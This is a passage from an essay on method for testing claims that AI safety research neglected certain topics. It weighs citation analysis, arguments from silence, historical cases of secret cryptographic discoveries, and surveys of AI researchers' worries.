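A peak does not show that an old text influenced a discovery either. The oldest reference in the 2004 paper that announced graphene's isolation dates from 1981. The discoverers did not discuss the history of the subject until three years later, and citations to three of the four early works did not rise sharply until about two years after the discovery. Researchers may have built on those works, or they may have looked for precursors once graphene had become famous. Marx and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish these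 possibilities, and that specialists need to read the texts behind each peak.

The results also depend on which papers are included. *Revolutions in science* (2022) warns that including too many papers on the fringes of a subject leads to mistakes about its origins. For a claim about AI safety, the choice of corpus would matter as much here as it does for counts, because conference papers and forum posts might trace back to quite different earlier work.

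### Main paths

Main path analysis also uses references, but it follows chains of them. If a 2010 paper cites one from 2000, and a 2020 paper cites the one from 2010, the three form a chain along which an idea could have travelled. *Order in Innovation* (2023) notes that the first study of this kind traced the research that led to the discovery of DNA's structure.

The most common version counts how many chains run through each citation. In an example from Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, two chains lead from the oldest paper to a paper D, a paper E cites D, and two chains lead from E to the newest paper. The link between D and E therefore lies on 2 × 2 = 4 chains:

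chains through a link = (chains leading to it) × (chains leading on from it)

The main path is the chain with the highest total when one adds up these numbers for all its links.

Price and Evans tested the method on artificial networks and on more than twenty real ones. They found that simply choosing the chain with the most links gives similar results. They also argue that any single path is too narrow, since many papers almost as important lie just off it, and recommend looking at all the papers on any of the longest chains.

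This helps only for papers that have citations. Cook and Karp could not have cited Levin, so his paper would not lie on any chain between theirs, however the chains were counted. *Main-path analysis and path-dependent transitions in HistCite(TM)-based historiograms* (2009) adds that one can expect a main path in a self-contained field, one that builds little on outside knowledge. A critic who says that a field ignored outsiders is often complaining that it is too self-contained. The main path would then show how the field's own members influenced one another and would omit the outsiders' work, even if it came first.

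### Papers that wake up late

Some papers, which researchers call "sleeping beauties", go almost unnoticed for years and then become popular. A field may have overlooked these papers and later found them useful.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measure how strongly a paper fits this description. They plot its citations per year and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. A paper that sleeps and then wakes stays far below this line until near the end. Their beauty coefficient, B, adds up the shortfalls:

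B = sum from t = 0 to t_m of (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t after publication, t_m is the year with the most citations, and ℓ_t is the height of the line in year t. Dividing by c_t gives less weight to years in which the paper already had citations, and the "max" prevents division by zero in years when it had none.

Take an invented paper that peaks at 10 citations in its fifth year. The line rises by 2 a year.

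| Year (t) | Citations (c_t) | Line (ℓ_t) | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | (2 − 1) / 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | (4 − 0) / 1 = 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | (6 − 2) / 2 = 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | (8 − 1) / 1 = 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The total is 14. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score 0. The awakening year is the year when the paper's citation count is furthest from the line, which is year 4 here.

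Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers. The 1958 paper on graphite oxide that also produced a peak in the graphene study ranked second, with a score of 10,769. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2007. E. B. Wilson's 1927 paper, which introduced the interval that Silva and Oduro used for their count of zero, ranked tenth, and its rise began in 1999.

Estimates of how common sleeping beauties are depend on the definition. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) looked at 989,205 physics papers that had no citations in their first five years. Only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance of becoming a sleeping beauty at about one in a thousand for medical papers with few or no citations in their first five years. Ke and colleagues object to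 such thresholds. They found a continuous range of scores, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and conclude that late recognition is not exceptional.

Researchers in other disciplines often bring attention to a long-neglected paper. For about 80% of the thousand papers that scored highest for delayed recognition, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. A field may therefore be slow to notice useful work because it was written in another field, not because anyone read it and rejected it.

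The coefficient has two weaknesses as evidence of neglect. It cannot identify a paper that is still overlooked, because a paper nobody has ever cited scores 0, just like one that was popular at once. An early warning that AI safety researchers still ignore would therefore not stand out. Few citations also do not mean that people ignored the idea. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis is on the list with an awakening year of 2002, but statisticians had been using the technique for decades by then, mostly without citing Pearson.

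### What a missing citation shows

Medical researchers have measured how often authors leave out earlier work that they should cite. *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (Robinson and Goodman, 2011) used 227 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials on the same question, to identify 1,523 trials and group the related ones. It then checked whether each trial's report cited the related trials published more than a year earlier.

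The median report cited 21% of the earlier trials. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 23% cited none and another 23% cited only one. The median number of earlier trials cited was two, however many there were. The cited trials contained only about a quarter of the earlier participants, so citations did not favor the larger trials either.

Robinson and Goodman could not find out why authors did not cite earlier trials, and they note that some authors may have considered those trials when planning their own. Authors may also cite a review that summarises earlier trials instead of citing each one. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* found that the share of trial reports citing such a review rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% since 2020, an improvement that a count of direct citations would miss.

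A short calculation shows how little one missing citation is worth. Suppose there is an even chance that an author knew of an earlier text, and that authors who know of such texts cite them 21% of the time. If the author does not cite the text, the chance that they knew of it falls only from 50% to 44%:

(0.5 × 0.79) / (0.5 × 0.79 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%

Authors who know of a text probably cite it more than 21% of the time, since some authors in the study had presumably not heard of the earlier trials. At a rate of 80%, the chance would fall to 17%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how thoroughly people in the field cite work they know. An investigator can estimate this by checking how often they cite a text that everyone in the field has read.

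Marx and colleagues describe two reasons why authors stop citing an original source. The first, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation", is that an idea becomes so familiar that nobody thinks it needs a reference. The second is that authors credit a more recent writer who cited the original, and the original is forgotten. Both happen to successful ideas, so a lack of citations can mean that a field absorbed an idea completely.

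People can also follow a recommendation without citing it. *Citation analysis did not provide a reliable assessment* reaches this conclusion about core outcome sets, agreed lists of the results that every trial on a condition should measure. To find out whether trials used a list, researchers have to check what the trials measured.

### Citation gaps between countries

Some gaps follow national borders. To find them, one can compare how often researchers in country A cite papers from country B with how similar the two countries' abstracts are. Both measures are expressed as standard deviations from the average, so that one can subtract them:

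citation gap = citations − similarity

If B's abstracts resemble A's one standard deviation more than usual, but researchers in A cite B half a standard deviation less than usual, the gap is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5.

Across nearly 20 million papers from 1980 to 2012, the United States received many more citations than the similarity of the texts would predict. Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Japan also received more, while most countries received fewer. China went from receiving fewer than predicted to receiving more. The gap between the leading scientific countries and the rest grew over the period.

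These gaps are most useful for choosing where to search. If a country's researchers write about the same subjects as the hubs but the hubs rarely cite them, that country's journals are a good place to look for early statements that a search through references would miss. The gaps do not prove that anyone overlooked good work, because better papers attract more citations and similar wording is a rough measure of shared subject matter. Similar wording also does not show who had the ideas first. A country's papers may resemble American ones because its researchers had the ideas earlier or because they took them up later.

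Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, examined how concentrated research on AI bias is. Of the 692 papers they collected, 48.7% had an American first author, as did 58.3% of those on general methods for defining fairness and reducing bias. They give particular weight to the second figure because researchers in areas such as medicine adopt those general methods. Citations were even more concentrated. The median paper had 9 and the mean was 93.5, and three papers received about 22% of all citations.

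They also compared the number of papers from each country with the median number of citations those papers received. They found no significant correlation (0.07) and concluded that volume and influence are unrelated. The evidence for this is thin, because with only eleven countries the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.55 to 0.64.

These figures don't show who raised a topic first, since a country can produce half of a field's papers without having started any of its debates. Shrestha and colleagues' collection is also a poor place to look for forgotten predecessors. They acknowledge that they drew mainly on English-language databases, and they then added papers by following citations, which leads to work that other researchers have already noticed.

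### Safety measures in languages other than English

Suppose a critic claims that people outside the AI safety hubs were the first to point out that safety measures tested mainly in English work less well in other languages. A trace could start with Yong and colleagues' review of language-model safety research, which appeared earlier. The review cites twelve papers for the statement that several commercial models were less safe in other languages. One is from 2023 and also has Yong as its first author, nine are from 2024, and two are from 2025.

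A reference list gives the date of the version cited, and a conference paper may come out many months after its preprint, so Yong may not have been a year ahead of everyone else. One of the 2024 papers appeared at that year's ACL conference, but the four chatbots it tested all date from 2022 or 2023, so its authors could have made the finding in 2023 as well. To put these papers in order, one would need to know when each first appeared online, perhaps to the day.

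The looser claim that harmful content in languages other than English needs its own research would have an earlier origin. In 2021, researchers published work on detecting disinformation in Bulgarian and offensive language in Nepali on social media. But they studied what people post rather than how well a model's safety measures work, so they did not anticipate the narrower claim.

Search terms can also miss relevant papers. Yong and colleagues found that 50.6% of English-only safety papers never say that they studied English, so a search for papers that mention English would miss about half of them. Developers may also have stated the limitation in the documents they release with a model before anyone outside the company demonstrated it, and a search confined to research papers would not find this.

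Whether outsiders raised the topic first depends on who counts as an outsider. When the 2025 review came out, Yong was at Brown University, which is in the United States but not in any of the cities named in the LessWrong post on hubs. Three of the other four authors worked at Cohere Labs, part of an AI company with its own safety policy. Based on Yong's affiliation, a critic worried about the field's concentration in a few cities could count Yong as an outsider, but one worried about researchers in poorer countries could not.

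Influence on developers is a separate question. Yong and colleagues examined 24 of the highest-ranked language models whose developers had published reports on them. Twenty supported many languages, but the reports on only five described both safety training and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output in more than one language. Some developers may do this work without reporting it, but few had documented a response, though researchers had been publishing the finding for about two years.

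### Translation by AI

The languages an investigator can read limit how far back a trace can go, though AI has made this limit less important. In *The Levin Translation* (Computational Complexity, 2024), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls that in the 1980s he found his adviser and several Russian speakers translating a new Soviet paper word by word, in case it proved that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, which it did not. When Fortnow wanted a better English version of a paper by Levin in 2024, he gave the Russian text to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and had a readable translation after a short conversation.

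The text he was working with was not obscure. Trakhtenbrot had reprinted an English translation of it in 1984, but called the translation awkward and said it misrepresented some of Levin's statements. The larger benefit for an investigator is being able to read dozens of untranslated papers. Most will turn out to be irrelevant, so paying a translator to rule them out would rarely be worthwhile.

Fortnow's conversation also shows how translation can obscure an author's meaning. Claude first wrote that Levin discussed "mass problems", a literal translation of a Russian term for a whole class of questions rather than a single case. The English abstract on the journal's website has "large-scale problems", which suggests a different meaning. When Fortnow asked about the word, Claude said that the Russian phrase was "likely" the standard one, although it had the Russian text, and offered ten alternatives.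 Fortnow decided to leave the word out, and Levin's abstract now refers to "several well-known problems". The change does little harm here, but tracing who raised a topic first can depend on whether an author meant one case or a whole class.

The proofs are a more serious problem because Levin's paper, like many Soviet papers of the time, did not include any. Fortnow asked Claude to supply them for fun. Claude did, but warned that they were educated guesses and might not match Levin's own. If a version with these proofs circulated without the warning, a reader could easily believe that Levin had published them in 1973. Anyone who bases a claim of priority on an AI translation should have someone who reads the language check the decisive passage against the original.

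## What silence in print shows about what people knew

Levin presented his results at seminars in 1971 but did not submit them to a journal until June 1972. Anyone who searched Soviet journals in between would have found nothing, and might have concluded that nobody in Moscow had thought of NP-completeness. That conclusion would be an argument from silence, an inference that people did not know of something because their surviving texts do not mention it. Critics of AI safety research make the same inference when they conclude that the field was unaware of a topic because it published nothing on it.

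### When historians trust silence

In their late nineteenth-century manual *Introduction to the Study of History*, Langlois and Seignobos trace the argument from silence to an everyday feeling: "If it were true, we should have heard of it." They think it fails in most cases, because people never write down most of what happens and most of what they write is lost. It works only if the author would have known the fact and had reason to mention it, and if the relevant texts survive.

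Langlois and Seignobos disagree with historians who assume that lost documents contained nothing interesting, because manuscripts survive by chance. They add that people often see things without recording them. Earthquakes, rabies and stranded whales, for example, turn out to be much more common than people think once someone starts collecting reports. Authorities also keep some facts out of the record, such as secret government acts and the complaints of the poor, so a historian who finds no complaints from peasants may wrongly conclude that the peasants were content.

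Langlois and Seignobos do accept silence as proof when an author set out to list every fact of a certain kind and must have known them all. The Roman historian Tacitus tried to list the peoples of Germany, so they infer that a people missing from his list did not exist at the time. That seems too confident, since Tacitus could have missed a people, but his silence is better evidence than a Roman poet's. They also trust silence about anything so striking that the author could not have left it out. They argue that if the Franks had held regular assemblies, Gregory of Tours would have had to mention them when he described the lives of the Frankish kings.

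Most AI safety papers are more like the poet's work than like Tacitus's list. A paper on one method of attacking chatbots has no reason to mention unemployment. The closest thing to Tacitus's list is a framework that tries to cover all the main risks of AI, like many of those behind the MIT AI Risk Repository. If no such framework mentions a risk, that is better evidence of ignorance than the risk's absence from a thousand narrower papers. Even then, the omission may be deliberate. *Astra*, the Indian risk taxonomy, deliberately leaves out cognitive erosion and explains why. Without that explanation, readers could easily have mistaken the omission for ignorance.

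John Lange set similar conditions in *The Argument from Silence* (1966). Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, reports that Lange tried to turn the argument into a logically valid proof and concluded that it needed probabilities instead. Lange doubted that historians could determine those probabilities, because a historical event may be unique, and expected them to keep relying on hunches. Milstead answers that a range of reasonable guesses still shows how strong an argument could be.

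### The chance that a silent group knew

In another paper, *The Argument from Silence* (2014), Timothy McGrew proposed three questions for making such guesses. If the event happened, how likely is it that the author noticed it? If the author noticed it, how likely is it that he or she recorded it? And how likely is it that the record survived and reached historians today? Multiplying the three answers gives the chance that we would have a record. Milstead's examples start from even odds that the event happened. If each answer is 90%, the chance of a record is 73%, and its absence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each answer is 67%, that probability stays below 60%.

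A neglect claim usually concerns what people knew, not whether something happened, so the calculation needs a small change. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks at the texts, that a group was aware of a topic. Let m be the chance that an aware group would have published something about it that a search would find. The group was aware and silent with probability p(1 − m). It was unaware, and therefore silent, with probability 1 − p. So the chance that a silent group was aware is

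p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + 1 − p)

| Chance of awareness before the search (p) | After finding nothing, if m = 0.9 | If m = 0.5 | If m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 11% | 18% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 47% |
| 80% | 29% | 67% | 78% |

Silence is strong evidence of ignorance when m is 0.9, but it barely changes the estimate when m is 0.1. In the second case, a critic who thought the group was probably aware before the search should still think so afterwards.

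m can be this low without extreme secrecy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone who knows of a risk writes about it, a 40% chance that their employer lets them publish, and a 50% chance that the critic's search finds the result. Then m is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Even a perfect search would raise m only to 0.2. If the odds that a group knew of the risk were even before that search, there would still be a 44% chance that it knew after the search found nothing.

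Critics therefore need to estimate m, which they can do roughly by putting a positive control through the same search.

Relying on somebody else's account of the literature weakens the argument further. Milstead's main example is Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of orthodox Christianity, who argued that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. His evidence was that Eusebius, a later church historian who had many texts that are now lost, does not report Papias mentioning them. McGrew's three questions apply twice here, once to Papias and once to Eusebius. If all six answers are 95%, the probability that Papias did not know the Gospels rises from 50% to 79%. If all six are 60%, it rises to only about 51%. A critic makes the same kind of argument by concluding that AI safety researchers were unaware of a topic because a review article lists no papers on it.

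Silence may still be useful when nobody would expect a record. Brewer notes in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that scientists who study the distant past seldom expect to find traces of any given event, yet they regularly argue from the absence of traces. Brewer defends the practice because it helps them decide which related hypotheses to investigate. Similarly, an unexplained gap in the AI safety literature can be a good reason to ask researchers what they knew, even if it is poor evidence that they knew nothing.

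### Cryptographers who kept quiet

For a long time, cryptographers assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. Public-key cryptography removes this requirement. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested the idea in print in 1976. For the next two decades, a reader of the open literature would have concluded that nobody had thought of it much earlier.

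James Ellis thought of public-key encryption while working at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that the idea came from a wartime report by the Bell telephone company. The report described a phone line on which the recipient adds noise, so that an eavesdropper hears nothing useful, and then subtracts it to recover the speech. Ellis realised that the recipient could take part in encryption too, and proved in a secret report of January 1970 that this was possible in principle. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, essentially the same as RSA, which three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced in 1977. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked out a method almost identical to one that Diffie and Hellman published in November 1976.

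GCHQ revealed none of this until December 1997, when it began putting the papers online. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to have invented the idea independently. For GCHQ, m was close to zero because, as Ellis explains, cryptographers benefit from telling their adversaries as little as possible, whereas most scientists benefit from publishing first.

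GCHQ had been just as silent in the 1960s, when its staff did not know. Ellis writes that everyone, including him, thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret, so nobody had reason to look for an alternative. An outsider could not have told from the silence whether the staff were ignorant, as they were then, or keeping a secret, as they were in the 1970s.

The IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977, knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. In this method, an attacker has the target machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a known way. The cipher combines the same key with both messages, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them at that step. Some differences in the output then turn up more often than they would by chance, and with enough pairs the attacker can work out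 the key. Researchers outside IBM did not publish the method until 1990.

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of the cipher's designers, explains why the team said nothing about the attack. IBM published the cipher but, after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), withheld the reasons for its design. Those reasons would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and ended the United States' lead in cryptography. Outsiders noticed the omission, and many guessed that IBM was hiding a trap door, a deliberate weakness. In fact, IBM was hiding how the team had made the cipher stronger.

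Coppersmith helped design the cipher, admits to strong opinions about it, and was writing twenty years after the event. But readers can check much of his account against the cipher itself, which has been public since the 1970s. One of the design rules he lists limits how often a given difference between two inputs can produce the same difference between the outputs, and the attack relies on such repetitions. Other researchers had already worked out several of the rules by studying the cipher.

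A product can be evidence that its designers knew something they didn't publish. If a chatbot refuses a narrow set of questions about growing a virus but answers other biology questions, its developers have probably thought about that danger, even if they haven't published a paper on it.

Dated documents and design choices are much better evidence than a later claim to have known. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, noted that the NSA had sometimes claimed to have developed public-key cryptography before hearing about it from the British or the press, but that outsiders could not tell whether this was true. GCHQ, by contrast, could show them reports from 1970 and 1973.

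### The missing fission papers

*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) discusses a story in which Sherlock Holmes infers that a dog knew a night-time visitor because it did not bark. A Soviet physicist made a similar inference from scientific journals during the Second World War.

In February 1941, Maslov could still refer to numerous recent papers on nuclear fission, most of them published abroad, in a letter to the Soviet defence commissar (*About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*). In 1942, Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from new foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's short biographical article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He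 wrote to Stalin, recommending that the Soviet Union resume its research and build a bomb. Intelligence reports confirmed the Western project, and in 1943 the authorities recalled Flerov from the front.

Ignorance could not explain this silence, because the scientists concerned had been publishing on fission shortly before. Flerov had to compare other explanations. Suppose he had thought there was a 20% chance of a secret weapons project, and that the papers would disappear with 90% probability if there was one but only 5% if there was not. Their disappearance would then have raised his estimate to 82%:

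(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 82%

But the war could also have moved physicists to other work. If the papers had a 30% chance of disappearing for that reason, even without a weapons project, Flerov's estimate would have risen to only 43%. His conclusion was correct, but how well the evidence supported it depends on how likely he should have thought such explanations were.

If an AI company publishes regularly on one danger and then suddenly stops, its researchers still know about the danger. They may have lost interest, moved to another company, or found something they do not want to share.

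In 2026, Anthropic published the details of some cryptographic findings and withheld the details of others. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". For the same company in the same year, m was therefore much lower for the details of a dangerous finding than for those of a harmless one.

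GCHQ and IBM hid even the fact that they had found something, while Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had. Outsiders also have some confirmation from the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). But without the discovery dates, outsiders cannot establish which company made its discovery first, or how long either knew before the announcement.

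### Reasons for silence in AI safety

Safety researchers have several possible reasons for not publishing what they know. How much each one lowers m has to be judged topic by topic.

Researchers who study weapons and cyberattacks have the most reason to fear spreading dangerous ideas. Someone who discovers how to make a chatbot help with a biological weapon cannot describe the method without teaching it, so they may tell only the developer. They have less reason to keep quiet about the general danger, which companies already discuss in their safety policies. Silence about biological weapons altogether would therefore be stronger evidence of ignorance than silence about a particular method, which is very weak evidence.

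Commercial secrecy covers a wider range of topics. A company may withhold a finding because it would help a competitor or embarrass the company. The former OpenAI employee who described staff searching drafts for unflattering implications was talking about the second reason. The psychologists Madsen and Yousefi suggest that a source's silence often reflects conflicting motives. A company that writes at length about future dangers but not about a harm its current product causes may still know about that harm.

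Company rules also affect how much the size of a group matters. Suppose that each person who knows of a risk has a 2% chance of publishing something about it, and that they all decide independently. If k people know, then

m = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^k

If five people knew about the risk, the chance m that at least one of them would mention it in print is about 10%. If a hundred knew, m is 87%, so silence would be good evidence that the risk was not widely known, though a few people could still have known. That inference fails if the hundred people work for one company and need the same department's permission to publish. They may all stay silent, as IBM's designers did, and then m is hardly higher for a hundred people than for one.

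Other topics may seem too obvious to write about, since researchers have little reason to publish what they think all their colleagues already believe. Or a topic may seem unpublishable because it lacks a new method or an experiment. A researcher who notices that people get bored checking an AI system's work, for example, may not see how to turn this useful observation into a conference paper. Such remarks are more likely to appear in a forum post or a conversation over lunch, so a search that includes forums will have a higher m for these topics than one limited to conferences.

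A field's defenders can use these reasons to excuse almost any gap after the fact, so they should have to show that a reason applies to the topic in question. Fear of helping terrorists cannot explain a lack of papers on safety filters that work badly for speakers of African American English, because describing that problem would not help terrorists. Embarrassment could explain why a company does not publish on it, but would be a poor explanation for silence among university researchers who study companies' products. If people did know, they should also have left some trace, such as a private warning, a change to a product or an internal document.

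### Knowledge that changes nothing

Critics can argue that a field still neglected a topic its members knew about if that knowledge had no public effect. A person harmed by an AI system, for example, is no better off if researchers had privately predicted the harm.

Schneier makes a similar criticism of GCHQ. He accepts that its mathematicians discovered public-key cryptography first but argues that they "never understood its significance". Soldiers get their keys through a chain of command and seldom need to exchange messages with strangers, as businesses and private individuals constantly do. He adds that the first military device to use public-key cryptography did not appear until the 1980s, long after academics had written about it.

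Schneier probably overstates what the British missed. He writes that they did not see their discovery as a way to manage keys, but Ellis begins his history with the armed forces' difficulty in managing huge quantities of them. Schneier also claims that digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message, never occurred to the British. Ellis does not discuss signatures, but he warns that he will leave out specific applications, so his silence shows little. His admission that GCHQ failed to anticipate one major class of public-key methods is much better evidence of what its staff missed. The public got no benefit from GCHQ's discovery until outsiders made it again.

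IBM's team used its secret knowledge to protect everyone who relied on DES, but designers of other ciphers got no warning. Some of the first published attacks of this kind were on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. NTT's designers might have made it stronger if IBM had published in 1974, although attackers would have learned the method too. Whether IBM neglected the problem therefore depends on whether the question is about DES users or everyone who used encryption.

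Critics who adopt this broader meaning of neglect should say so from the start, because it changes which evidence could prove them wrong. A dated internal memo about a risk would refute the claim that AI safety researchers did not know of it, but not the claim that they did too little. The memo may even support the second claim, but critics who make that claim also have to show what the researchers should have done and what difference it would have made.

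Publishing is not always the best response to finding a weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their methods secret and restricted access to the findings, but they reported the weaknesses to the US government and supported the government's call for a faster move to cryptography without them. They have also promised to move their own systems by mid-2027, so outsiders can then judge part of their response without seeing the attacks.

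## Surveys, interviews and internal documents

Investigators can ask a field's members what they knew, or read what those members wrote to one another at the time. Either approach can show that researchers knew about a topic without publishing on it, which a literature search cannot. But people's answers depend heavily on the question, and outsiders seldom see all of an organisation's internal documents.

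### Recognising a worry and naming one

The best-known survey of AI researchers is by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They showed 1,345 of them eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Of this group, 79% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI systems that manipulate public opinion on a large scale, and 73% did so for authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations.

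Researchers publish far less on such topics than these figures might suggest. Strauss and colleagues, for example, found few company papers on areas such as misinformation and persuasion. It would be wrong to infer from such counts that AI researchers see no danger in manipulation.

The survey is weaker evidence that the respondents had already thought of the danger. They read about manipulation in the question itself, so someone who had never considered it could still agree that it sounded serious. Similarly, people in King and colleagues' keyword experiment failed to think of many words that looked relevant once somebody suggested them.

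An unprompted answer is better evidence of awareness than a prompted one. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers an open question in the summer of 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a method between the two, asking 272 experts in late 2025 to pick their three greatest concerns from a list of 24.

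| Question | Manipulation | Concentrated or authoritarian power |
|---|---|---|
| How much concern does each of eleven scenarios deserve? (2023) | 79% | 73% |
| Which three of these 24 risks concern you most? (2025) | 22.1% | 23.5% |
| What one thing most worries you? (2024) | 1.9% | 3.9% |

The risks in each column are not identical. For example, Saeri and colleagues' category, "disinformation & influence", is broader than manipulation. But most of the difference probably comes from how many worries each person could express. A researcher who worried about manipulation, but more about unemployment, would count towards the 79% and not the 1.9%.

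The 1.9% is therefore a minimum, and it does not show how many others knew of manipulation. But manipulation came readily to mind for about 70 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, which refutes any claim that no AI researcher had thought of it.

O'Donovan and colleagues also gave their respondents a list of possible harms, so readers can compare the harms people selected with those they mentioned in their own words. Respondents most often selected disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In their own words, 8.8% mentioned misinformation, at most 5.1% mentioned privacy or training data, and about 2% mentioned fraud or security.

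Small changes of wording can matter as much as the choice between a list and an open question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines would be able to do every job. The first group's forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 and the second group's by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Other changes make no difference, as when about 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority whether or not the definition they read included work on bias as an example.

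A survey designed to measure awareness could begin with an open question that allows any number of answers. It could then show a list, ask which risks people had thought about before that day, and include one risk that the designers had made up. Suppose 44% claim to have thought about a real risk and 20% claim to have thought about the invented one. If people who had never considered the real risk make false claims at that same rate, then

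share who had thought about it = (0.44 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 30%

A list also limits respondents to what its designers know. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that only 115 people, about 9% of those shown the eleven scenarios, added one of their own. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from a review of 74 existing frameworks, so a danger that researchers discussed privately but left out of every framework could hardly have appeared on that list.

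A survey may list a topic and still get no usable answers about it. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, but the severity scale covered only harm to people and their institutions. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts.

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and read one another's reasons between rounds. This helps a group reach a considered judgement, but an expert may learn of a danger from the study itself. Only the first-round answers could show what experts had thought of beforehand, and even those were given after a prompt.

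### Who answered

The two large surveys covered AI researchers in general, few of whom work on safety. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, treats this in its *FAQ* as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. The 79% figure therefore mostly reflects the views of people outside the field. It is compatible with safety researchers having overlooked manipulation while other AI researchers worried about it.

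*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a smaller survey that separates safety researchers from academics and industry professionals. It also measures familiarity with safety research, which is closer to awareness than concern is. But it covered only 111 people. If 37 of them were safety researchers and none had heard of some topic, the 3/n rule means that up to 8% of all safety researchers could still know of it, or about 90 people in a field of 1,100. The rule also assumes a random sample rather than volunteers.

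Most people invited to a survey do not take part. About 15% of those invited took Grace's 2023 survey. If 79% of these respondents worried about manipulation, they made up only 12% of the people invited. The share among everyone invited could be anything from 12%, if nobody else worried about it, to 97%, if everybody else did. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires assumptions about the people who did not reply.

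Critics think the people who did not answer the survey differed from those who did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He felt many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who fear human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar objection and add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns instead that such surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential.

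AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that it paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. It also checked the answers of people who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

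This check is a good answer to the charge that a few very worried people produced the 5%. But people who could barely remember thinking about the subject, or had only come across it in conversation a few times, gave the same typical answer as everyone else. Researchers studying awareness can therefore learn little from a prompted answer about whether a person had considered the question before.

AI Impacts also says that its survey had a much better response rate than O'Donovan's, which it puts at 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures are based on 99,516 invitations, but the 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the survey, while the 4% counts only the 4,260 whose answers went into the analysis. Both rates are well below 15%, so O'Donovan's percentages are a less reliable guide to what AI researchers in general think. They still support the conclusion that at least some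 researchers were aware of a risk.

The mix of respondents also affects the percentages. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men, but only 18% of respondents were women. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 6% instead of the reported 4.5%.
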